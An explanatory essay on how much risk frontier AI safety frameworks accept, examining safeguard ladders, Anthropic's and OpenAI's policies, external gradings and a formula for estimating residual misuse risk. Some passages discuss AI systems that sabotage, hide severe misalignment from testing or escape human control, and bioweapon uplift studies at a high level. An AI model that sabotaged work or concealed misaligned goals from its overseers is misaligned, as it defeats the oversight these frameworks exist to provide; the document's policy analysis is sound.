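# How much risk AI safeguard ladders accept, and whether their levels should state it in numbers

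## What a safeguard ladder is and what risk it leaves

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its day. Few companies build such models, and many of those that do publish a safety framework. In this document, the company describes the severe harms its models might contribute to, how it tests for the abilities behind those harms, and what protections it will add when a model has them. Most of these documents cover help with biological weapons and with cyberattacks. Some companies call theirs a "responsible scaling policy" or "preparedness framework".

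METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first framework appeared that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable" (quoted and examined in Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, 2024). METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published a framework by December 2025. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish one, with fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that it is not yet clear exactly what counts as a violation.

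### How a ladder works

Many frameworks use a safeguard ladder, a series of capability thresholds that each require stronger safeguards than the last. A capability threshold describes something a model can do, such as giving a person with basic scientific training significant help in making a biological weapon. Each threshold and the safeguards it requires make up one rung.

A developer using a safeguard ladder first evaluates its model with tests meant to draw out everything it can do, such as expert question sets, hacking exercises, and trials that compare novices who have the model's help with novices who don't. It then compares the results with the threshold for the next level. If the model falls clearly short, the existing safeguards stay as they are. If the model has reached the threshold, the developer applies that level's safeguards, which may include filters on dangerous requests,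 monitoring of users, restricted access, and tighter security around the model's weights (the numerical parameters from which a thief could run a copy). Once these are in place, the developer releases the model or continues training it until the next evaluation is due. Most frameworks also provide for a halt if the safeguards aren't ready. Of the twelve in METR's overview, nine contain conditions for stopping a release and eight contain conditions for stopping development.

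*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes developers who use thresholds as tripwires, where crossing one means "do not release", from developers whose thresholds trigger a set standard of protection. Only the second kind of threshold belongs to a ladder. At each rung, the developer may go ahead with a model that has a dangerous ability once the required protections are in place, and going ahead always leaves some risk.

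### Risk before and after the safeguards

*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) uses the ocean to distinguish hazard from risk. The ocean is a hazard, meaning a source of danger, and the risk of crossing it is great in a rowboat but small on the liner *Queen Elizabeth*. The paper expresses this as a rough equation, risk equals hazard divided by safeguards, and concludes that more safeguards can make the risk as small as anyone likes, but never zero.

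Invented numbers for the crossing can illustrate four terms. If 1 in 100 travellers dies crossing by rowboat, that is roughly the inherent risk, the risk with no safeguards. If 4 in a million passengers die on the liner, that is the residual risk, the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. Marginal risk is the risk something adds to a chosen baseline. If 3 in a million passengers die on a rival line's ship on the same route, choosing the liner adds a marginal risk of 1 in a million for someone who would otherwise have taken the rival's ship. The traveller's risk tolerance, the most risk he will accept, is 2 in a million per crossing.

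The residual risk is twice his tolerance, but the marginal risk is half of it, so whether he should board depends on which kind of risk his tolerance applies to. A tolerance is of little use until its owner has said which kind that is.

An AI model's inherent risk is the risk it would pose if the developer released it with no protections, and its residual risk is what remains after filtering, monitoring and security. Marginal risk is measured against a baseline, often a world in which competitors' models are already available. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers use quite different baselines, including human performance, the company's own previous model and competitors' models. They warn that if the baseline keeps moving, total risk can rise unnoticed because each increase looks small.

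### Why a capability threshold is not a tolerance

A capability threshold sets when a developer must act, but not how much risk may remain afterwards, so two developers with the same threshold can accept very different risks. Suppose a model at that threshold, released without safeguards, would lead to a mass-casualty attack with a chance of 1 in 100 each year, and that the risk falls in proportion to the share of dangerous requests the safeguards stop. A developer whose safeguards stop 90% of those requests accepts a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year. One whose safeguards stop 99.9% accepts a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year, a hundred times lower.

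Risk can also change while the model stays the same. More people may try to misuse it, find ways round its filters, or get cheaper laboratory equipment. For this reason, *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from an Oxford meeting of experts, proposes that developers sort systems by expected harm, taking account of the users and their surroundings, and treat capability tests as just one input.

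Developers can reasonably answer that capability is the thing they can measure. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), an industry brief, concedes that capabilities are "an indirect proxy for risk" but describes direct risk estimates as hard to make reliably, because there is no historical record, the failures may be of kinds nobody has seen, and the outcome depends on how people and institutions respond. Koessler and colleagues accept much of that. They recommend that companies first decide how much risk is too much, use that limit to help place the capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds to make decisions. There is therefore a good case for running a ladder on capability tests as a stand-in for a risk limit, but somebody still has to set the limit.

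### What a complete tolerance contains

Kaplan and Garrick held that analysing a risk means determining what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. A risk tolerance turns those answers into limits, and it must specify how likely a harm of a given severity may be, over what period, and for whom.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 10% limit on the yearly chance that a large language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The limit includes a harm, a likelihood and a period. It is less clear whether it covers one company's model or every model on the market, and the difference between the two is large.

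Leaving out part of a risk figure, such as the period it covers, can change its meaning a good deal. A 1% chance every year comes to nearly 10% over ten years, so a limit of 1% per year is about ten times looser than a limit of 1% per decade. If five developers each hold themselves to 1% a year, and their risks are independent, the public faces a combined risk of almost 5% a year. Caputo and colleagues note that most discussion concerns individual companies' processes, while society accepts the risk from all of them at once. The number of people exposed also matters. One expected death a year is a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 for each person in a village of a thousand, but 1 in 100 million for each person in a country of a hundred million. Regulators therefore often use two measures, individual risk (one person's yearly chance of dying from the hazard) and societal risk (the yearly chance of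 an event that kills at least a given number of people).

Stelling and colleagues scored twelve AI frameworks and found none that expressed a risk tolerance as both a severity and a probability. The closest were a few definitions of severe harm, such as OpenAI's threshold of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, but these did not include an acceptable probability.

Multiplying severity by likelihood gives a single figure, the expected number of deaths, but that figure can be the same for very different hazards. A hazard that kills one person every year has the same expected toll, one death a year, as a hazard that kills 10,000 people at once, on average once in 10,000 years. Over fifty years, the first kills about fifty people, and everyone can see the deaths. The second has a 99.5% chance of killing nobody in that time and a 0.5% chance of killing 10,000 people.

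A regulator can check the estimate for the steady hazard against recorded deaths and correct it. The record for the rare hazard would probably be empty, and would look the same if the true frequency were once in 2,000 years. Kaplan and Garrick objected to the formula "probability times consequence" because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent small loss, and preferred "probability *and* consequence". Their fuller answer was a curve showing the chance of exceeding each level of damage. Campos and colleagues recommend the product of probability and harm as the long-term form of an AI tolerance, which is in tension with this objection. Their example states the two separately, and is the better model to copy.

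### The tolerance nobody wrote down

SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, argues that a developer chooses a risk tolerance even if it publishes only thresholds and safeguards. Its post *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* claims that companies defining a capability threshold are "picking an implicit quantitative risk tolerance", whether they realise it or not.

A conversation that reportedly comes up often illustrates the argument. It is about ASL-3, one of the AI safety levels in an early version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. One person thinks ASL-3 is too dangerous because a scenario that could kill more than a million people seems quite likely even with that level's safeguards. The other disagrees and puts the chance at about 5%. Asked whether 5% is acceptable, the second person says yes, because it would be hard to get the risk much lower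 and the risk of inaction is at least as high.

The two people began by disagreeing about whether some safeguards were good enough, and ended with two separate disagreements. Better tests and modelling could narrow the one about how likely the scenario is, but no test of the model could settle whether 5% is too much. SaferAI complains that publishing a threshold without its reasoning hides the disagreement about acceptable risk behind the one about likelihood.

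The 5% tolerance is also incomplete. A 5% chance of a million deaths means 50,000 expected deaths, but neither speaker mentions that figure or gives a period for the 5%. If the chance is 5% every year, the chance of the disaster happening within a decade is about 40%. If the 5% covers the whole decade, the yearly chance is about half a per cent, so two people who agree on "5%" could be accepting yearly risks that differ by a factor of ten.

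Campos and colleagues, also from SaferAI, make the argument more general. For any capability threshold and any risk tolerance, there is some minimum strength of safeguards that keeps the risk below the tolerance, so setting any two of these determines the third. In the example above, a bare risk of 1 in 100 a year and safeguards that stop 99% of dangerous requests imply a tolerance of 1 in 10,000 a year, even if no one calculates it. They add that few safeguards exist against the most consequential risks, so in practice a developer can mainly vary how capable a model it builds. If it is unwilling to limit capability, its tolerance is determined by the model's capability and the safeguards available.

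Safeguards never bring risk to zero, so a developer that goes ahead accepts the risk that remains. Koessler and colleagues say the same of every decision to train or release a frontier model: companies "necessarily accept some level of risk". Even when nobody has stated a risk tolerance, one can be inferred from the decision to proceed.

Nothing in the argument shows that anyone at a company calculated the figure. SaferAI suspects that some developers do such calculations privately and don't publish them because numbers seem unserious, but it offers no evidence. Stelling and colleagues found no documented process for setting a tolerance in any of the twelve frameworks, but these are public commitments, so the finding is weak evidence about what companies discuss internally. The figure also depends on whose estimate is used. If a developer believes the residual risk is 0.1% and it is really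 5%, a critic who says the company "accepts a 5% risk" is right about the risk it imposes but wrong about the risk it meant to tolerate.

Even a correct estimate gives only a lower limit on the risk someone would accept. Someone who goes ahead at 5% might also have gone ahead at 8%, and only a refusal would reveal the upper limit. The figure also applies only to a particular choice. *Approaches to Acceptable Risk* (Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues, 1980), a study for the US nuclear regulator, concluded that decisions about acceptable risk are choices between alternatives, so no all-purpose number can express what a society accepts. The second speaker's "yes" relied on the danger of doing nothing. If the same person were offered a three-month delay that would halve the risk, they might no longer accept 5%.

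To estimate the risk a safeguard ladder tolerates, a reviewer first records what the framework specifies about severity, likelihood, time period and people covered, and which of these it omits. The reviewer then takes one rung and estimates the risk that remains if its safeguards work as well as the evidence suggests. To this they add the risk that builds up before the next threshold triggers, because models can become much more capable without reaching it. The total, best given as a range, is the implied tolerance, which can be compared with figures published in other industries, especially nuclear power. Whoever sets the framework still has to choose a tolerance they can defend, convert it into pass marks for the tests at each rung, and decide whether to publish the number.

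## Finding what each framework says about acceptable risk

To find the risk tolerance in a framework, a reviewer can ask the same six questions about every rung:

1. What harm is the rung meant to prevent, and how bad must it be to count? Companies often put this definition in a footnote.
2. How likely may the harm still be once the safeguards are in place? If the answer is a word such as "low" or "sufficient", the reviewer should copy it exactly and look for a definition.
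3. What period does that likelihood cover?
4. What does the company compare the risk with? The baseline may be a world without AI, the models of a particular year, or whatever rivals have released.
5. Who decides that the safeguards are good enough, and who can overrule them?
6. What exception lets the company go ahead with weaker safeguards?

How firmly a framework commits a company depends on its verbs. "We will" is a commitment, "we expect" is a forecast, and "a developer should" may not bind the company that wrote it. The version also matters, because a framework can change often. Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026.

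### Anthropic's old promise and its replacement

From its first policy up to version 2.2 in May 2025, Anthropic promised not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk "below acceptable levels". It never gave a figure for an acceptable level. The promise was still absolute, since it concerned the risk from Anthropic's own models whatever other companies did. But under a footnote in version 2, Anthropic might lower its requirements if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic's added share of the risk would be small.

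Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from 24 February 2026, dropped the promise. The policy, which reached version 3.4 in July, explains the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which the total risk depends on every developer. If one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for.

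Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the post that announced the change, gives further reasons. The company's tests could not establish whether models had definitely passed a threshold. Models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the same tests don't show that it is high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available before it ended. Governments had moved slowly. Finally, the safeguards for higher levels might be impossible for one company to build alone. RAND, a research organisation that grades the security of model weights, describes its top level, SL5, as "currently not possible". Anthropic considered defining the higher levels so that it could easily comply, but decided this would undermine the policy's intent.

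Of these reasons, the impossibility of some safeguards bears most directly on risk tolerance. Uncertainty about whether a model has crossed a threshold calls for better tests or a wider safety margin, and Anthropic says it applied safeguards early in doubtful cases. But if no company can protect its weights against the strongest attackers, a company with an absolute limit has to stop at the rung that requires this protection or change the limit, as Anthropic did.

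Whether the collective action argument justifies this depends on how much risk Anthropic's model adds and how much its research removes. Suppose other developers' models carry a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe and Anthropic's model would add 0.2 percentage points. If the research Anthropic can do only by staying at the frontier cuts the other developers' risk by 0.3 points, going ahead lowers the total to 0.9%. If it cuts that risk by only 0.1 points, going ahead raises the total to 1.1%. The policy contains no estimate of either effect, so readers can't tell which case Anthropic thinks it is in.

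*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reports the policy advocate Nathan Calvin's objection that version 3 "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop" when the company cannot give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered Calvin's wider criticism with a list of sacrifices the company had made, including delaying its Mythos model. Those decisions are evidence that Anthropic will sometimes make sacrifices for safety, but outsiders can't hold the company to past decisions as they could to a written limit.

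### Anthropic's standard at each rung

Version 3.4 has four rungs. For each one, Anthropic lists a capability threshold, its own plans as a company, and its recommendations for the whole industry. The standard for acceptable risk is among the recommendations, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following unilaterally.

The lowest threshold concerns known chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as science undergraduates, make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. Anthropic recommends that the developer then make a strong argument that individuals and small teams "will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm" by using the product or stealing the weights.

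The threshold for novel weapons covers models that could replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. These weapons could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. The standard is the same, but it now has to hold against well-resourced attackers as well as small teams.

Another level covers misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend. It applies when a company relies heavily on such systems and they could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. The developer should argue that its systems "will not" commit such sabotage.

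The last rung covers AI that automates research, especially AI research. The developer should argue that its models don't make any user, even one backed by a leading state, or any malicious employee significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. It should also argue that the models are unlikely to cause one on their own.

Anthropic's own commitments are weaker at the more dangerous levels. For known weapons, it commits to maintaining or improving the protections it calls ASL-3 and expects to keep meeting the industry standard. It also expects to meet the standard for misaligned systems, but declines to guarantee this in either case. For novel weapons, it promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3 across more uses, plus policy recommendations to governments, but does not say whether it expects to meet the standard. For automated research, it "broadly" expects to lead the industry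 in reducing risk but can't guarantee the safety of such advanced AI.

At the lower levels, the only firm minimum Anthropic sets is therefore for the strength of its safeguards. If models improve while the safeguards stay the same, the residual risk can rise without Anthropic breaking any commitment.

Anthropic uses numbers to define capabilities but not to state the likelihood of a catastrophe. It treats the automated-research threshold as crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the rate of AI progress doubles and automation plausibly explains much of the doubling. It gives a worked example of what "double" means.

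The missing number matters more now that Anthropic has stopped using AI Safety Levels to define future requirements. Each level used to have a list of required controls, and an outsider with access could check whether each was in place. Anthropic found the lists too rigid and now asks for an argument about results. Whether that argument succeeds depends largely on what "significantly more likely" means.

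The phrase fits very different levels of risk. Suppose that small groups have a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a catastrophe without the model's help. If an increase of one tenth counts as significant, the standard allows the model to add almost 1 in 10,000. If only a doubling counts, it allows almost 1 in 1,000. If the starting chance is 1 in 100 instead, both allowances are ten times larger. All four allowances fit the wording, though the largest is a hundred times the smallest.

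Anthropic's standard for safeguards also lacks a baseline. For novel weapons, a footnote measures what a team would "otherwise" need against a world with only the best AI models of 2023, but it applies to the capability threshold, not to the safeguard standard. The standard is therefore open to the problem of moving baselines that Ziosi and colleagues described.

The policy also doesn't define how sure a developer must be of its risk estimate to have a "strong argument." This is separate from how much risk the developer may leave. For example, the policy doesn't specify whether a developer that is 99% sure its model less than doubles the risk has a stronger argument than one that is 60% sure its model adds none.

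### How Anthropic decides that the remaining risk is justified

Anthropic no longer promises an acceptable level of risk, but it now commits to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. For each threat, the report must analyse "remaining absolute risk", Anthropic's term for residual risk. Anthropic also promises to say when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from other companies' models.

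A Risk Report must include a risk-benefit determination, which explains whether Anthropic believes the benefits justify the risks, and why. The amount of risk Anthropic accepts can therefore rise with a model's benefits. Suppose a model's benefits to the world are worth $50 billion a year and a catastrophe would cost $5 trillion. The benefits equal the expected loss when the yearly chance of catastrophe is 1%. If the benefits doubled, that chance would double to 2%. In practice, the limit would also depend on how Anthropic valued lives and the chance of irreparable losses, and the policy prescribes no method for valuing either.

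Weighing benefits fits Fischhoff and colleagues' view that accepting a risk means choosing between alternatives. But the policy doesn't explicitly require Anthropic to compare releasing a model now with releasing it later or to fewer people.

Who decides depends on the argument Anthropic uses. Normally, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee who runs the policy, make the final decision and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. If an argument about marginal risk, measured against other companies' models, plays "a major role" in the decision, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report. The report must then also compare competitors' models and safeguards, set out any benefits of continuing, and describe what Anthropic has done to raise public awareness and encourage regulation.

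This check is useful because more people have to approve a decision that relies on an argument any competitor could make. Its weak point is the word "major". The officer who approves ordinary reports also interprets the policy, so that officer's judgement about the role of marginal risk could decide whether the board and the trust get a vote. Anthropic must commission an external review when a report covers models past the automated-research threshold and omits important information from its public version, or when the trust asks for one. The outside reviewers publish their criticisms but don't get a vote.

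### What Anthropic would do about competitors

Anthropic sets out its commitments about rivals in an appendix. Two of them include a promise to delay, and both apply only to "highly capable" models, those past the automated-research threshold:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and release until it has one or no longer believes it has a significant lead.
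- If strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make strong arguments that catastrophic risk is contained, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay until it can.

Anthropic makes a weaker commitment to adopt a competitor's better safeguard when it could do so at similar cost, but this doesn't necessarily involve delay.

Neither promise to delay applies when a competitor with weak safeguards is close behind, because Anthropic then isn't clearly in the lead and not all its competitors are careful. Anthropic gives this situation as its reason for rewriting the policy, and commercial pressure would probably be strongest then. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider pausing" in cases the appendix doesn't cover, which leaves it free to pause but doesn't commit it to pausing.

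The burden of proof also favours going ahead. Anthropic must delay only if it has "clear evidence" that it leads or "strong evidence" about all its competitors, and it admits that it will often lack the information to tell. A company that wanted uncertainty to favour caution could instead delay unless it had strong evidence that a careless competitor was close behind.

### "Low", "unlikely" and "very unlikely"

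In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) said that the new reports would "quantify risk across all our deployed models". But the headings of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describe risk in words, not numbers. In the section on misaligned AI, expected harm from known misalignment is "low". Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere and that testing has missed is "very unlikely", and if a model does have it, catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

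Combining such words can produce a wide range of results. Suppose "very unlikely" means 1 in 20 and "somewhat likely" means 60%. The chance that a model has hidden severe misalignment and that the safeguards fail to contain it is then 5% times 40%, or 2%. If the same words mean 1 in 200 and 80%, the result is 0.1%, twenty times lower. Anthropic also argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, which would reduce both figures, but the size of the reduction depends on what number "unlikely" stands for.

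A reviewer should check the report's definitions section and overall risk assessment for a probability range attached to each word. Even a defined range can be wide. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, for example, defines "very unlikely" as any chance between 0 and 10%. If a company used the term that way for a global catastrophe, most people would want to know which end of the range it meant.

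thezvi summarises METR's response to an Anthropic Risk Report as questioning the method while affirming that the risk is low. But METR and Anthropic could both call the risk low and still differ tenfold on its probability, or disagree about whether that probability is acceptable.

### OpenAI's promise to "sufficiently minimize" risk

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm more precisely, as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. The framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself, with two levels for each. A model reaches "High" when it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm. It reaches "Critical" when it poses a meaningful risk of opening an entirely new route.

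OpenAI won't release a model it rates High until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. For a model it rates Critical, the same standard also applies during development. "Minimize" alone would mean reducing the risk as far as possible, but "sufficiently" allows OpenAI to stop earlier, and the framework doesn't specify the level of risk at which it may stop.

Someone at OpenAI has to judge that level each time. For each model at these rungs, the company compiles a Safeguards Report that includes an assessment of the residual risk. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from different departments, reviews the report and recommends whether to go ahead. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. An unwritten risk tolerance could easily shift from one meeting to the next, particularly if the membership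 changed.

OpenAI's framework explicitly allows it to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, publicly acknowledge the change, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, sharing information to support that claim.

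The reasoning is that attackers who can use an unguarded model elsewhere gain little from a guarded one, so extra safeguards at OpenAI prevent little harm. But the condition about overall risk gets easier to meet as the world gets more dangerous. Suppose weaker safeguards would add 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of severe harm. If other models already put that chance at 1%, OpenAI might call the increase small. If the chance were 0.01%, the same increase would make it eleven times higher. The requirement to stay "more protective" is also easy to meet when the other developer has no safeguards. Only the public acknowledgement reliably shows outsiders that OpenAI's risk tolerance has changed.

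OpenAI also considers competitors in its ordinary decisions, where none of those conditions apply. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it must consider the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning other companies' models that have crossed the thresholds and the protections on those models. OpenAI could therefore accept more risk because of its competitors without formally invoking the clause.

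OpenAI uses different baselines for different decisions. To decide whether a model has reached High for biological weapons, it compares the model's help with that of the tools available in 2021. Because this baseline is fixed, the threshold doesn't drift upwards as models improve. OpenAI judges the safeguards partly against what rivals have released, so the risk it accepts can change with their releases.

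### OpenAI's governance framework and its promised rewrite

In May 2026, OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements, including California's and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses in a single incident. The older framework's threshold of "thousands" of deaths is at least twenty times higher. OpenAI (2026) says that the older framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks, so both definitions are in use.

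The governance framework comes closer to the language of risk tolerance. OpenAI says it estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and from loss of control over a model. It won't deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds "acceptable levels", and it leaves a safety margin, for example by treating a model as past a threshold when tests can't rule that out. When it accepts a model's risk, it records a justification, including foreseeable conditions that would invalidate it.

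A probability estimate and a severity cut-off are most of what a risk tolerance needs, but OpenAI's section on accepting risk doesn't specify what probability is acceptable. The wording suggests that a limit exists, though it would fit equally well if the company decided case by case.

The older framework may soon change. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. The same day, Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named Astra as the company's first model at Critical and linked to the April 2025 version of the framework as the one in force.

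In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. The framework also called for halting development at that level until OpenAI had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The September post includes a section on the safeguards required for critical capabilities, so a reviewer has to look outside the framework for the standard for its most dangerous level.

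Later posts use similar wording. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes reviews, at each stage from research to public release, of whether the combined protections are "sufficient". OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) dates to 30 November, extends the idea of a ladder to the whole industry. It proposes limits on how far AI may surpass people, with "sufficient safeguards" required before developers pass each threshold. OpenAI would set the thresholds using several tests and perplexity, a measure of how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. At the first threshold, developers would have to show that they can reliably monitor their models.

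The proposal also contains what looks like an absolute limit: OpenAI would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. Without a probability, it is hard to know what this rules out. A developer could accept a 1% chance that its next model ends human control without choosing to surrender control, and the proposal doesn't say whether that chance is too high. It also doesn't mention a new Preparedness Framework, so a reviewer should use the April 2025 text after checking that it hasn't been replaced.

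### The answers side by side

The table gives each company's answers by rung. None of the rungs specifies a period, so the table has no column for one.

| Framework and rung | Harm | Likelihood allowed | Baseline | Who decides | Exception or limit on the promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known chemical and biological weapons | Catastrophic harm by individuals or small teams | Not "significantly more likely" | Not stated | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; board and trust too if marginal risk plays a major role | Expects to meet the standard, with no guarantee |
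| Anthropic, novel weapons | Harm at least comparable to COVID-19 | Not "significantly more likely" | AI models of 2023, for the capability threshold only | Same | Doesn't say it expects to meet the standard |
| Anthropic, misaligned AI | Sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely | "Will not" happen | Not stated | Same | Expects to meet the standard, with no guarantee |
| Anthropic, automated research | Catastrophe caused by users, insiders or the AI itself | Not "significantly more likely"; "unlikely" for the AI itself | Not stated | Same | Promises delay in only two situations involving competitors |
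| OpenAI, High | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | "Sufficiently minimize" | Tools of 2021 for the biological threshold; other companies' models for safeguards | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | May lower safeguards if a competitor lacks comparable ones |
| OpenAI, Critical | Same | "Sufficiently minimize", including during development | Other companies' models for safeguards | Same | Same, but development halts until a Critical standard exists |
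| OpenAI, governance framework | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in one incident | "Acceptable levels" | Tools of 2021 for the middle biological tier | OpenAI, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group and outside experts where appropriate | None in the section on accepting risk |

Other large developers use similar language. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* requires a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, that the company has reduced severe risk to an acceptable level. Under its *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025, Meta holds back a model that gives significant help towards a catastrophe until safeguards reduce the risk to "moderate". The framework describes moderate risk as the absence of significant help but doesn't define "significant". xAI's August 2025 framework includes numbers, such as a requirement that a model answer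 fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests, but these are pass marks for tests and don't measure the likelihood of a disaster.

### What independent graders found

Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria based on risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how companies identify, analyse, evaluate and reduce risks, and how they govern the whole process. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%. None of the twelve frameworks had a complete risk tolerance, so a company can't get one by copying its competitors.

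The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, had a panel of experts grade eight companies for its *AI Safety Index* of December 2025. The 35 indicators covered safety frameworks as well as subjects such as current harms, governance and information sharing. Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ overall, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five a D or lower. Because the grade combines so many subjects, a company could improve it considerably without saying anything about the risk it accepts.

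Neither grading measures how much risk a company accepts. A framework could earn credit on the question about likelihood by openly accepting a 10% yearly chance of catastrophe, but not by keeping the chance at 1 in a million without saying so. The gradings also predate version 3 of Anthropic's policy and OpenAI's governance framework. Anthropic's current policy might gain credit for requiring an analysis of remaining risk and lose some for dropping its unconditional promise, so its old score is a poor guide to how it would score now.

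The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival, has made the more pointed criticism that no framework states how much residual risk its developer accepts. MIRI was reading versions that predate Anthropic's rewrite and OpenAI's governance framework. The criticism still holds for both companies on the main point, because neither framework says how likely a severe harm is allowed to be after safeguards, or over what period. Anthropic now has to publish an assessment of the residual risk, and OpenAI says it estimates the probability of some harms, but neither framework gives a limit to compare the results with.

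## Estimating the risk left at one rung

Without a written limit, a reviewer has to work out how much risk a rung allows by estimating what remains once its safeguards are running. For misuse, where a person uses the model to cause harm, the estimate comes from multiplying four terms:

*harm added per year = attempts per year × chance of success the model adds to each attempt × share of misuse that gets past the safeguards × harm per success*

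Suppose five people a year try to start an epidemic. An unguarded model adds 0.2 percentage points to each person's chance of success, a tenth of the misuse gets past the safeguards, and a successful attack kills 100,000 people. Without safeguards, the model adds about 1 percentage point to the yearly chance of an epidemic. With them, it adds 0.1 points, or 100 expected deaths a year. These inputs are illustrative, but they resemble published estimates for this threat.

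### The evidence for each term

Counting attempts requires a definition of an attempt. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) count only cases in which a novice with less than $30,000 spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. A looser definition would add many half-hearted attempts with almost no chance of success, so the count and the success rate have to use the same definition. The evidence is mostly the history of terrorist plots, plus unpublished police and intelligence information.

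Evaluators can estimate how much a model adds to the chance of success by testing the model or by running trials with people, and the two methods can give opposite results. Scale Labs, working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and two universities, found that novices with AI help beat novices who had only internet search on computer-based biosecurity tasks, and on several tests also beat trained experts. But making a pathogen takes laboratory work as well as knowledge. Epoch AI noted in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that existing evaluations arguably miss these physical obstacles, and that laboratory trials would probably be needed to settle the question.

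Active Site, a non-profit, has since run such a trial. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports that 153 novices spent up to eight weeks on laboratory tasks with all the materials but little instruction. Everyone had the internet, and one group also had AI models from the summer of 2025, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed. In the AI group, 5.2% finished the three main tasks, compared with 6.6% of the others.

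Those percentages fit four successes among 77 people and five among 76. With so few successes, the result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate to about a fifth of what it would otherwise be to AI nearly tripling it. It is also weak evidence about any model released since.

Developers can estimate the share of misuse that gets past their safeguards by paying people to attack them. That share can rise after release as users tell each other what works. The remaining risk may also depend on who gets through. If only the most able tenth of attackers get past the safeguards, and they gain three times as much from the model as the average attacker, the remaining risk is three times the risk without safeguards multiplied by one tenth.

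Filters also do nothing against someone who has the weights. In the example above, suppose thieves have a 5% chance each year of stealing the weights and passing them to would-be attackers. Theft then adds about 0.05 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic, compared with 0.1 points from attackers who get past the filters. A reviewer should calculate the risk from theft separately and add it to the total.

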